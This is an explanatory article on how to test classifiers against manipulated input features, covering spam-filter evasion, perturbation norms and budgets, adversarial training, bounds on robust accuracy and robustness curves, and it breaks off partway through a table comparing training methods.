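# Testing classifiers against manipulated input features: benchmarks, perturbation sizes and fair comparison of defences

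## What it means for a classifier to withstand manipulated features

A classifier assigns a case to a class based on some of the case's measured properties, which are called features. Banks run classifiers on loan applications, mail services on incoming messages, and antivirus companies on programs. A feature can be the brightness of one pixel, an applicant's income or the number of times a word occurs in a message. Learning algorithms produce some classifiers from many labelled examples, and experts write others by hand.

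People who dislike a classifier's decision can often change its input features. Adversarial machine learning is the study of this problem, and much of the work in the field concerns measuring how often a classifier still decides correctly after someone has altered its input. These measurements are easy to get wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to such tests, that most published defences soon failed when other researchers examined them, and blamed much of this on the difficulty of testing.

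### A spam filter and its boundary

In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, examined two common kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. They learn differently, but both give each word a weight, positive if the word points to spam and negative if it points to legitimate mail. Both add up the weights of the words in a message and block it if the sum exceeds a threshold. Lowd and Meek used half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and ended up with just under 290,000 features.

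Let x be the list of a message's feature values, w the list of weights and b the threshold with its sign reversed. The score is w·x + b, which is the sum of each feature value multiplied by its weight, plus b. A positive score means spam. A rule of this form is linear, and the points with a score of zero make up its decision boundary. With two features, the boundary is a straight line in a plane. The same geometry applies with 290,000 features, although it can't be drawn. Each message is a point, and a spammer who edits a message moves its point towards the non-spam side of the boundary.

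The easiest edit is to leave the sales pitch alone and add innocent words. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with weight −0.01 therefore moves that message 1% of the way to the threshold. A spammer who guessed innocent words from public text collections needed 150 words or fewer to get half of the blocked spam past either filter. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed 30. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already padded their mail with them.

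### Noise, attackers and applicants

Features change for very different reasons. As the failure of the random words suggests, a classifier's performance on one kind of change can be a poor predictor of its performance on another.

Random noise, such as a sensor flicker or a typing error, isn't chosen to make a classifier fail, so the relevant measure is average performance. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) accordingly defines corruption robustness as the probability of a correct answer when corruptions occur about as often as they do in the real world. A tester can estimate this probability by sampling.

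An attacker searches for a change that makes the classifier wrong, so the tester has to know the worst case. Random sampling is little use for finding it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure.

A classifier can withstand random noise much larger than the crafted changes that defeat it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered images of handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable to people, but accuracy was still 51%. Random changes to many features mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses changes that all shift the classifier's output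 in the same direction. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, showed that for a linear classifier whose weights point in a random direction, noise typically has to be larger than the smallest harmful change by a factor on the order of √d, where d is the number of features. For a digit image of 784 pixels, √d is 28.

Some people change their features to get a favourable decision, whether or not that decision is correct. Researchers call this strategic manipulation. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. The number of books in the parents' household correlates highly with success at school, so an admissions office might use it as a feature. Parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books. If their child is a good student and gets in, the decision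 is correct and the school benefits too. The parents have to buy the books, however, and will not do so if the books cost more than admission is worth to them.

The line between attackers and applicants is not sharp. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) already included a penalty for each feature the spammer changes, because a message edited too heavily no longer sells anything. Attackers and applicants differ in their aims, and therefore in which decisions count as failures.

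The early work was on spam. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped the assumption that the adversary knows the filter and gave algorithms for reverse engineering a linear rule. Nonlinear classifiers then came to be seen as safer. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recounts that, as late as 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, but that attack was suited to linear rules. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues followed the gradient, the direction in which a classifier's output changes fastest, and easily evaded PDF malware detectors, including nonlinear ones. Szegedy and colleagues independently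 found that deep neural networks misclassify images after changes that people can hardly see. The image result drew most of the attention, and Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers wrongly date the whole field from 2014. Strategic classification became a subject of its own with the paper by Hardt and colleagues, formally published in 2016, although *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) credits Brückner and Scheffer with a similar game, also about spam, in 2011. More recently, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) returns to the image problem, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that in strategic classification even a locally best rule is hard to compute.

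### Perturbations, budgets and robust accuracy

A perturbation, δ, is the change that turns x into x + δ. A norm measures its size. L∞ is the largest change to any single feature, L2 is the straight-line distance between x and x + δ, and L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. L0 is the number of features that changed, and is usually called a norm although it does not strictly meet the mathematical definition. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size that the evaluation allows. In an image test with an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.1. Choosing ε is a separate problem, because a perturbation within the budget should not change the correct answer.

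Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test cases that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under every perturbation within the budget. For each case with features x and true class y, let r be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier f give a wrong answer, with r = 0 if the answer is wrong already. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \Pr\big[\,r(x,y) > \varepsilon\,\big], \qquad r(x,y) = \min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \neq y\}.$$

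Suppose five test cases have r equal to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. Clean accuracy is 80%, because the classifier gets the case with r = 0 wrong even without manipulation. Robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.3 and 40% at a budget of 0.5. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) uses the complement, robust error, which is the share of cases for which some input within distance ε gets a wrong answer.

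Computing r exactly is usually infeasible for complex classifiers, so testers run attacks, which search for harmful perturbations. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into fixed-budget attacks, which look for an error within a given ε, and minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. An attack can miss a harmful perturbation that exists, so the robust accuracy measured on a set of test cases can be higher than the true value for those cases but not lower.

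### The exact distance for a linear rule

Linear rules are the exception, because their r can be derived exactly. A linear rule gives a correctly classified input x the score w·x + b, and a perturbation δ changes that score by w·δ. To reach the boundary, δ must cancel the whole score, so |w·δ| must be at least |w·x + b|.

How far can a perturbation of a given size move the score? The answer is the dual norm of w, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines as the largest value that |w·δ| can take when δ has size 1 or less. The dual of L∞ is L1, the dual of L1 is L∞, and L2 is its own dual. In general the dual of Lp is Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality then sets a ceiling on the effect of any perturbation:

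$$|w\cdot\delta| \;\le\; \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p .$$

Since the left side has to come to at least |w·x + b|, the size of δ has to be at least |w·x + b| divided by the dual norm of w. Some perturbation always attains that minimum, so the bound is the distance itself:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{|w\cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

Risse and colleagues prove the formula in this way and also give the perturbation that attains it. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits the result to Melachrinoudis in 1997. The distance is the score that the attacker has to remove, divided by the most that one unit of change can remove. Doubling all the weights and b doubles every score but changes no distance, so a raw score is a poor measure of safety.

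Take a rule with weights (3, 1) and a case with a score of 2.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of (3, 1) | Distance to the boundary | Smallest change that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2/4 = 0.50 | −0.5 on both features |
| L2 | √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.16 | 2/3.16 ≈ 0.63 | −0.6 on the first, −0.2 on the second |
| L1 | max(3, 1) = 3 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | −0.67 on the first, nothing on the second |

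Each change in the last column lowers the score by exactly 2. Under L∞, moving the second feature as far as the first doesn't make the perturbation larger, so the attacker moves both. Under L1, the sizes of the changes to each feature are added together, so the attacker changes only the feature with the largest weight.

The same case thus has a different margin in each norm. With a budget of 0.6, it counts as a failure under L∞ and as a success under L2 and L1. The choice of norm can also change which of two rules is safer. Suppose a competing rule has weights (3.5, 0) and also gives the case a score of 2. Because it uses only one feature, its margin is 0.57 in every norm. It is therefore safer than the first rule under L∞ but less safe under L2 and L1.

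Spammers followed the L1 logic long before anyone described it in these terms. They could alter only a few words if the message was to stay readable, so they changed the words with the largest weights first. Biggio and Roli describe the early remedy, which was to train filters with more even weights so that spammers had to change more words. This is consistent with the formula, in which a smaller maximum weight gives a larger L1 distance.

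Spreading weights evenly does not protect a linear classifier under L∞. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that if n weights have an average magnitude of m, an L∞ budget of ε, which lets each feature change by at most ε, can shift the score by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of features. They tested this on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on unaltered images to 99% when each pixel could change by up to 0.25.

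### Training against the worst case

A designer can build this worst case into training. Ordinary training picks the parameters θ (for a linear rule, w and b) that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the answers get worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst allowed version of each case in place of the case itself:

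$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here S is the set of allowed perturbations, for example those of L∞ size at most ε. The inner maximum is an attack on the current classifier, and the outer minimum adjusts the classifier to do well despite that attack. Researchers call this procedure adversarial training. For a two-class linear rule, the inner problem has an exact solution, since the strongest L∞ attack shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a neural network, the designer must run an attack throughout training and hope that it comes close to the maximum.

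In an early version of adversarial training by Goodfellow and colleagues, a digit network misclassified 17.9% of crafted images, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training. As a control, they trained two networks on images with random noise added, using the same maximum change per pixel. This gave little or no protection, as the networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of crafted images. Mądry and colleagues later reached more than 89% accuracy on digits against the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

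### Why a score needs its threat model

All of these percentages depend on the threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change. The attacker's goal matters because only some errors are useful to the attacker. A malware author gains when a malicious program passes as harmless, but usually has no use for a harmless program being flagged as malicious. The norm and the budget describe what the attacker can change, and changing the norm alone reversed the ranking of the two rules above.

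Which classifier is harder to attack can also depend on what the attacker knows. With both of Lowd and Meek's filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But its most innocent feature had a weight of −0.63, against −0.13 for naive Bayes, so a spammer who knew the weights might well have preferred to attack the maximum entropy filter. Spammers who had to guess, using lists of words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam, needed between 112 and 257 words against naive Bayes, depending on the source of the list, and between 149 and 735 against maximum entropy.

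Carlini and colleagues go further and argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. An attacker with no limits can replace the picture with a different one. Once the designers of a defence have stated their limits, critics must keep to them too. Suppose the designers claim to withstand L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, and somebody defeats the defence with changes of less than 0.1 per pixel. On an image of 784 pixels, such changes can have an L2 size of almost 2.8, which is over the stated limit. Carlini and colleagues consider such an attack worth knowing about, but not a refutation of the claim.

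## How the allowed size of a change is chosen

Testing at a single budget requires choosing that budget, and image researchers have settled on a few customary values. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they usually allow L∞ changes of 0.1 or 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, they allow 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. The denominator is 255 because computers store red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every colour value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the scale.

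Risse and colleagues knew of no published reason for any of these values. They also reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 reported results for only one budget.

Following custom makes papers easier to compare but doesn't help with a new dataset. The budget also affects which classifier is best, and Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) worked out why for two classes with normally distributed features in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. Suppose a feature averages +0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.2 can shift both averages to zero, so the feature no longer carries any information. The same attack would only reduce averages of +1 and −1 to +0.8 and −0.8.

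If all features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, a hundred of the weak features together give an error rate of 2.3% without an attacker, against 15.9% for the one strong feature. When an attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 0.2, the error rate rises to 50% for the weak features and 21.2% for the strong one. If a tester picks ε arbitrarily, the resulting ranking may therefore be arbitrary too.

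### What ε = 0.1 means

A budget is measured in the units of the features, and those units depend on how the data was prepared. Min-max scaling maps each feature's smallest value in the dataset to 0 and its largest to 1. Standardising subtracts the feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. Raw features stay in euros, years or counts. Suppose a bank's applicants have incomes between 0 and 200,000 euros with a standard deviation of 25,000, and ages between 18 and 78 with a standard deviation of 12.

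| Features | ε = 0.1 lets income change by | ε = 0.1 lets age change by |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaled | 20,000 euros | 6 years |
| Standardised | 2,500 euros | 1.2 years |
| Raw | 10 cents | about 5 weeks |

An attack may appear highly effective in the first row but be harmless in the third, although a paper would report ε = 0.1 for both. Min-max scaling is also sensitive to outliers. Adding one applicant who earns 2 million euros to the dataset raises the allowed change in income from 20,000 to 200,000 euros for everybody.

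Work on decision trees, which classify a case through a series of threshold questions, mostly uses min-max scaling. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, scaled every feature to the range 0 to 1 and trained their trees with an ε between 0.05 and 0.3, depending on the dataset. They note that giving each feature its own ε would make the scaling unnecessary. Vos and Verwer (2022), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, also allow separate limits for increases and decreases, but their experiments use a single ε throughout. Separate limits would suit a spam filter, because a spammer can add innocent words more freely than remove the words that advertise the product.

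The same problem is harder to notice with images. Many networks first standardise pixel values. If an attack program works on the standardised values, and the standard deviation is 0.25, a nominal limit of 0.03 allows a change of only 0.0075 on the original scale, so the attack is weaker than it appears. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, avoid this by treating the standardisation as part of the classifier and measuring every change on the original scale from 0 to 1.

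### How far apart the classes lie

Once the scale is fixed, a tester still needs some way to judge whether 0.1 is a lot. Risse and colleagues propose the inter-class distance, which is the distance from a case to the nearest case with a different label. They scaled six datasets to the range from 0 to 1, removed duplicates and corrupted entries, and found these smallest distances:

| Dataset | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
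|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.88 | 3.03 | 19.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.36 | 2.00 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 0.27 | 3.61 | 130.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet (larger colour photographs) | 0.27 | 5.24 | 369.3 |
| Human activity (smartphone sensors) | 0.26 | 1.26 | 13.0 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.90 | 31.5 |

Turning one of these MNIST digits into an example of a different digit would require changing at least one pixel almost completely from black to white or from white to black. Some traffic sign images differ from an image of another kind of sign by at most 0.07 in any pixel value. Risse and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to demand robustness to changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, but impossible to achieve it on traffic signs.

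The order of the datasets also depends on the norm. Traffic signs lie closest together under L∞, but under L1 they lie further apart than the digits. One reason is that a sign image has 3,072 values and a digit image only 784, so L1 adds up small differences over more values. Therefore, no fixed factor converts a sensible L∞ budget into a sensible L1 budget.

A classifier must start to trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy when the allowed change reaches half the smallest distance between classes, because the attacker may alter an input from either class. If two differently labelled photographs are 0.27 apart, a change of 0.135 takes each of them to the midpoint, where the classifier must give a single answer that is wrong for one of the two. Risse and colleagues put the threshold at the full distance, roughly 0.25 for CIFAR-10, which is too high.

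Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data r-separated if cases from different classes are always at least 2r apart. They prove that for such data there is a classifier with perfect accuracy against perturbations of size r. It assigns each input to the class that has the nearest member. After a change smaller than r, a case is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so it is still classified correctly.

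Halving the distances lowers the limit for perfect robustness on the traffic signs to 0.035, barely above the 8/255 (about 0.031) customary for CIFAR-10. At a budget of 0.3, two perturbations can together cover a distance of 0.6. The most isolated sign in the sample of Risse and colleagues is 0.62 from its nearest differently labelled neighbour, so all but the most isolated signs would conflict with another.

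On the usual image benchmarks, however, Yang and colleagues found that the closest differently labelled training images were at least three times as far apart as the typical budget. The distances were 0.737 on MNIST, 0.212 on CIFAR-10 and 0.094 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They took the typical budget to be 0.1 for MNIST and 0.031 for the other two. They concluded that the low robust accuracy of trained networks comes from the training methods, since these datasets do not rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

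However, the smallest distance between images with different labels is sensitive to individual examples and to sample size. SVHN contains one image twice with different labels, which would make the distance zero. Yang and colleagues got 0.094 only after leaving out three of the 73,257 examples. For MNIST, the distance was 0.88 among the 10,000 images that Risse and colleagues used and 0.737 in the full training set.

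*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) sets the test size for random corruptions at half the smallest distance between any two cases of different classes. This value can be calculated from the dataset without judging what people can perceive, but the closest pair determines the test size for all the other cases.

### A ceiling for every classifier

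A more informative approach is to count how many cases are in conflict at each budget. Vos and Verwer do this for two classes, and the result is a ceiling on the robust accuracy of any classifier whatsoever. The procedure has four steps:

1. Around each case, mark its perturbation range, which is everything the attacker can turn it into within the budget.
2. Join two cases with a line if they have different labels and their ranges overlap. With a single ε for all cases, this happens when they are at most 2ε apart.
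3. Find a maximum matching, which is the largest possible set of lines in which no case appears twice.
4. Subtract the number of lines in the matching from the number of cases. The result is the largest number of cases that any classifier can get right under attack.

For example, a dataset might have one feature and six cases, with values of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 in class 0 and 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90 in class 1.

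| ε | Overlapping pairs (class 0 with class 1) | Size of the matching | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | none | 0 | 6/6 |
| 0.04 | 0.50 with 0.45 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 0.12 | also 0.30 with 0.45, and 0.50 with 0.70 | 2 | 4/6 |
| 0.21 | also 0.10 with 0.45, 0.30 with 0.70, and 0.50 with 0.90 | 3 | 3/6 |

A matching gives the right count because each matched pair causes at least one error, and the pairs share no cases, so the errors add up. The error is unavoidable because the attacker can move both cases in a pair to the same point. Counting all overlapping pairs would give too many errors. At ε = 0.12 there are three such pairs, but a classifier can resolve them all by accepting two errors, on the cases at 0.45 and 0.50.

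The other half of the proof, that some classifier always reaches the ceiling, uses a theorem by Dénes Kőnig. In a graph whose lines only run between two groups of points, the smallest set of points that touches every line is as large as the maximum matching. If we set aside the cases in that set, no overlaps remain among the others, so a classifier can be correct throughout each of their ranges.

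At ε = 0.12, a very simple classifier reaches the ceiling. The rule "class 1 if the value is above 0.50" gets four of the six cases right whatever the attacker does: 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90. At ε = 0.02, the ceiling is harder to reach. The class 1 case at 0.45 lies between class 0 cases at 0.30 and 0.50, so a rule with a single threshold gets at most five cases right. Getting all six right takes a rule that switches its answer three times. The true limit for a restricted family of classifiers may therefore be lower than the ceiling.

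At ε = 0.21 the ceiling is three out of six, and a rule that always answers "class 0" does just as well. Always predicting the larger class sets the floor for any evaluation of this kind. Perturbations cannot change an answer that ignores the features, so the rule's robust accuracy equals the larger class's share of the data at every budget. With two classes, the ceiling cannot drop below this floor, because a matching cannot contain more lines than the smaller class has members. If 95% of a bank's transactions are honest, a rule that never reports fraud has a robust accuracy of 95%, so a fraud detector that scores 94% under attack falls below the floor.

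In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues had already derived, for two classes, the bound that Vos and Verwer present as new. They used optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, and proposed using the bound to decide whether a budget is large or small. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, also arrived at a matching between the two classes. Vos and Verwer's contribution was to turn the bound into a rule for designing experiments.

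### Budgets between the ceiling and the floor

Vos and Verwer plotted the ceiling against ε for several tabular datasets and found that it fell at very different rates. At ε = 0.1, the ceiling for the cylinder-bands dataset had not moved, while the ceiling for blood-transfusion had fallen to the share of the larger class. An experiment that used 0.1 on both would therefore make no errors unavoidable on cylinder-bands, and no classifier could beat always predicting the larger class on blood-transfusion. Vos and Verwer criticise earlier comparisons of robust trees, including one of their own, for choosing budgets arbitrarily.

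To fix this, they choose three budgets for each dataset, at which the ceiling is 25%, 50% and 75% of the way up its range. If the larger class makes up 60% of the cases and the ceiling starts at 100%, the range is 40 percentage points wide, so the budgets are the values of ε at which the ceiling is 70%, 80% and 90%. In the example with six cases, the ceiling drops in big steps at 0.025, 0.10 and 0.20, so no budget gives exactly these percentages. With hundreds of cases, the steps are small enough not to matter. Vos and Verwer used such budgets to compare tree learners on eight datasets.

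This is a good way to find budgets at which classifiers can differ, and a clear improvement on using the same ε everywhere. However, it does not identify real attackers' budgets, because the features and labels it uses contain no information about how much money or effort it takes to forge a payslip or reword an email. The budget at the 50% mark may let applicants change their income by more than any of them could manage, or limit spammers to smaller changes than they can make for free. Setting budgets that reflect these limits requires separate evidence about the money and effort each change takes.

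The ceiling also applies only to the cases used to calculate it. Additional cases can create new overlaps, and the classifier that reaches the ceiling knows every label in advance. On images, where even large samples leave wide gaps between cases, the ceiling is often 100%, which is of little use to the tester. Bhagoji and colleagues compared 3s with 7s on MNIST, and the corresponding pairs of classes on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They put the L∞ results in an appendix and concentrated on L2 because the classes were so well separated under L∞.

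Current training methods may fall far short of the best accuracy possible at a given perturbation size. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, trained a network to tell planes, birds and ships apart in CIFAR-10 photographs. At an L2 budget for which the best possible error rate was close to zero, adversarial training could not get the error much below 60%. They attribute this gap to difficulty fitting the training images, so the greater difficulty of new images does not fully explain it.

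Dai and colleagues also extended the ceiling to more than two classes, where considering pairs of cases is no longer enough. For example, there may be three equally likely cases, each from a different class. If all three ranges share a point, the attacker can move every case there, and no classifier can get more than one in three right on average. If each pair of ranges overlaps but no point is common to all three, a classifier can guess at random between the two candidates wherever two ranges meet, and so get each case right half the time. The simple matching gives a ceiling of two in three in both situations, which is valid but higher than it needs to be.

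An exact calculation for ten classes would have to consider overlaps among up to ten cases at once, which required too much computation even for these small images. The larger groups seem to matter little at moderate budgets. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million overlapping triples and 10 million overlapping groups of four, and including them did not change the bound. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, derived similar limits for cross-entropy, the loss that most networks minimise in training. Cross-entropy also takes into account how confident each answer is.

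### Changes that alter the correct answer

All these calculations assume that a perturbation within the budget doesn't change the correct answer. If it does, robust accuracy counts the classifier as correct for keeping its original answer, which is now wrong.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether changes within the budget can alter the digit people see in an MNIST image. They tried this on 100 test images and counted an attempt as successful if more than 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. At the usual L∞ budget of 0.3, an automated method succeeded for 21% of the images and changes made by hand succeeded for 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

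These results seem to conflict with the distances above because those distances are measured only between images that somebody has collected. MNIST training images of different digits are at least 0.737 apart, more than the 0.6 that two perturbations of 0.3 can bridge. A change of 0.3 cannot turn ink into blank paper, but it can fade one stroke and shade in another until people read a different digit. The dataset contains no such half-faded digits, so the distances between its images overstate how much a digit must change before people read it as another.

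Tramèr and colleagues then examined a network that provably gives the original label for 87% of the test digits after any L∞ change of up to 0.4. Its labels matched those of the human judges for only 12% of the digits altered by hand and 60% of those altered automatically. The guarantee held, but it covered changes that altered which digit people saw, so the network still labelled an image as a 3 where people saw a 5. On such images, the labels from networks with higher robust accuracy differed from people's more often.

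To solve the problem, a better measure of distance would have to place every image that shows the same thing as a given image closer to it than any image that shows something else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example. The usual norms fall far short of this requirement. In their example, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is a change of L2 size 19, and so is adding random noise that leaves the bird in place.

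MNIST is unusual because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to such large changes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already concluded that researchers should choose the allowed size of a change carefully and ask people to label the altered images when the true label is in doubt.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 74% accuracy under a standard set of attacks at 8/255. They showed people the altered images that had fooled it, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fitted their original label. On that estimate, even people would score only about 90%. The human study was small, but a separate extrapolation from networks of different sizes also levelled off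 near 90%.

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the highest achievable accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 100% based on the distances between images, but roughly 90% based on human judgement. The lower figure is a better guide to what a network can be expected to achieve. If a tester treats a score of 74% as a shortfall of 26 points, that shortfall includes images the network may have classified correctly.

Tabular data has the same difficulty, and people cannot resolve it by looking at the data. Adding 20,000 euros to the income on a loan application is a perturbation of the same size in every norm, whether the applicant earns the extra money or only reports it. An applicant who only reports it is as likely to default as before, but one who earns it may be a better risk, so a changed decision could be correct.

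### One budget, spent in different ways

Even a well-chosen ε doesn't fix how the attacker distributes the change, particularly under L1, which limits only the total. With an L1 budget of 4, an attacker can move four colour values from one end of the scale to the other, or shift 127 values by 8/255 each. L1 attacks on neural networks, like those on linear rules, tend to make a few large changes, which raises the question of whether such large changes are necessary.

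Shirian and colleagues tested this by capping the change to any single value while keeping the L1 budget the same. They ran three attacks on six combinations of an ordinary network and a dataset. For each of the 18 settings, they looked for the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success, and it was never above 32/255. With these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, although the largest single change typically shrank by 80%.

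The attackers had spread their budget over many values. Shirian and colleagues measured this with an effective number of changed values, the square of the perturbation's L1 size divided by the square of its L2 size. It equals k if k values change by the same amount and the rest stay fixed. They also compared capped and uncapped perturbations with the same total L1 size. For one attack on photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, the cap raised the effective number from about 215 to about 1,770 and lowered the typical largest change from 0.46 to 0.016. The same L1 size can thus describe a few large changes or many small ones.

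Adversarially trained networks behaved less uniformly. Against one trained on L∞ perturbations, the strongest attack fell below 95% of its original success under every cap tested. Such a network has learned to withstand small changes to all pixels at once, so an attacker plausibly needs a few large ones. An L1 score alone therefore gives little indication of how a classifier would perform against an attacker who must keep each change small.

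A tester who wants to rule out large single changes has to build the cap into the attack. Trimming the perturbations afterwards gives a misleading result because the attack cannot use the freed budget elsewhere. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, one attack succeeded on 92% of images when it applied the cap from the start, but on only 4% when Shirian and colleagues trimmed its finished perturbations to the same limit.

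## Measuring over a range of sizes instead of one

A test at one value of ε gives a single point on the robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε, from ε = 0 upwards. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed the curve under this name but plotted robust error, the complement of robust accuracy. For the five test cases with r equal to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, the curve starts at 80% and falls by 20 percentage points at each of the last four values.

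Security researchers had drawn similar plots before. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) tested spam filters and detectors of malicious PDF files while raising the number of changes the attacker could make. Among classifiers that performed about equally well without an attack, the differences in performance grew with that number. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) covers spam filtering, biometric authentication and network intrusion detection, and reports that there is sometimes a trade-off between accuracy and security. Measuring both lets a designer consider that trade-off when choosing a classifier.

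### Two ways to draw the curve

With a minimum-norm attack, one run per case is enough to cover the whole range of sizes. The tester sorts the distances that the attack finds and, for any ε, counts the cases with a distance greater than ε.

With a fixed-budget attack, the tester needs several runs per case. The simplest way is to attack every case at every budget of interest. A binary search for each case is more efficient. The tester attacks at the middle of the range, moves to the lower half after a success or the upper half after a failure, and repeats. Ten attacks locate the smallest successful budget to within about a thousandth of the range. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) and a follow-up from the same group, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), built their curves this way.

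Binary search works only if success at one budget implies success at every larger one. A perturbation of size 0.1 is also allowed at ε = 0.2, so an attack that succeeds at 0.1 but fails at 0.2 has missed a perturbation that works. Carlini and colleagues treat any drop in success at a larger budget as a sign that the attack is flawed. Reusing each successful perturbation at all larger budgets removes these drops from the plot, but the attack itself is unchanged.

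Attacks can miss harmful perturbations, so either method can place a curve too high. If two measured curves are close together, their true order may therefore be reversed.

The curve depends on the norm. For a linear rule, Göpfert and colleagues showed that changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve along the ε axis, by a factor that depends on the weights. Going from L∞ to L2 stretches the curve of the earlier rule with weights (3, 1) by about 26%, but leaves the curve of the rule with weights (3.5, 0) unchanged. The curves of two linear rules can therefore cross in one norm but not in another. If the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the shape of the error curve. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. The L2 curve of robust error jumps from zero to one at ε = 1, whereas the L1 and L∞ curves rise in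 several steps.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Risse and colleagues compared five training methods on small CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture: ordinary training, adversarial training, the KW method (which minimises a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss), and two methods that push the decision boundary away from the training cases. The table gives robust error under L∞, so lower is better.

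| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| KW | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
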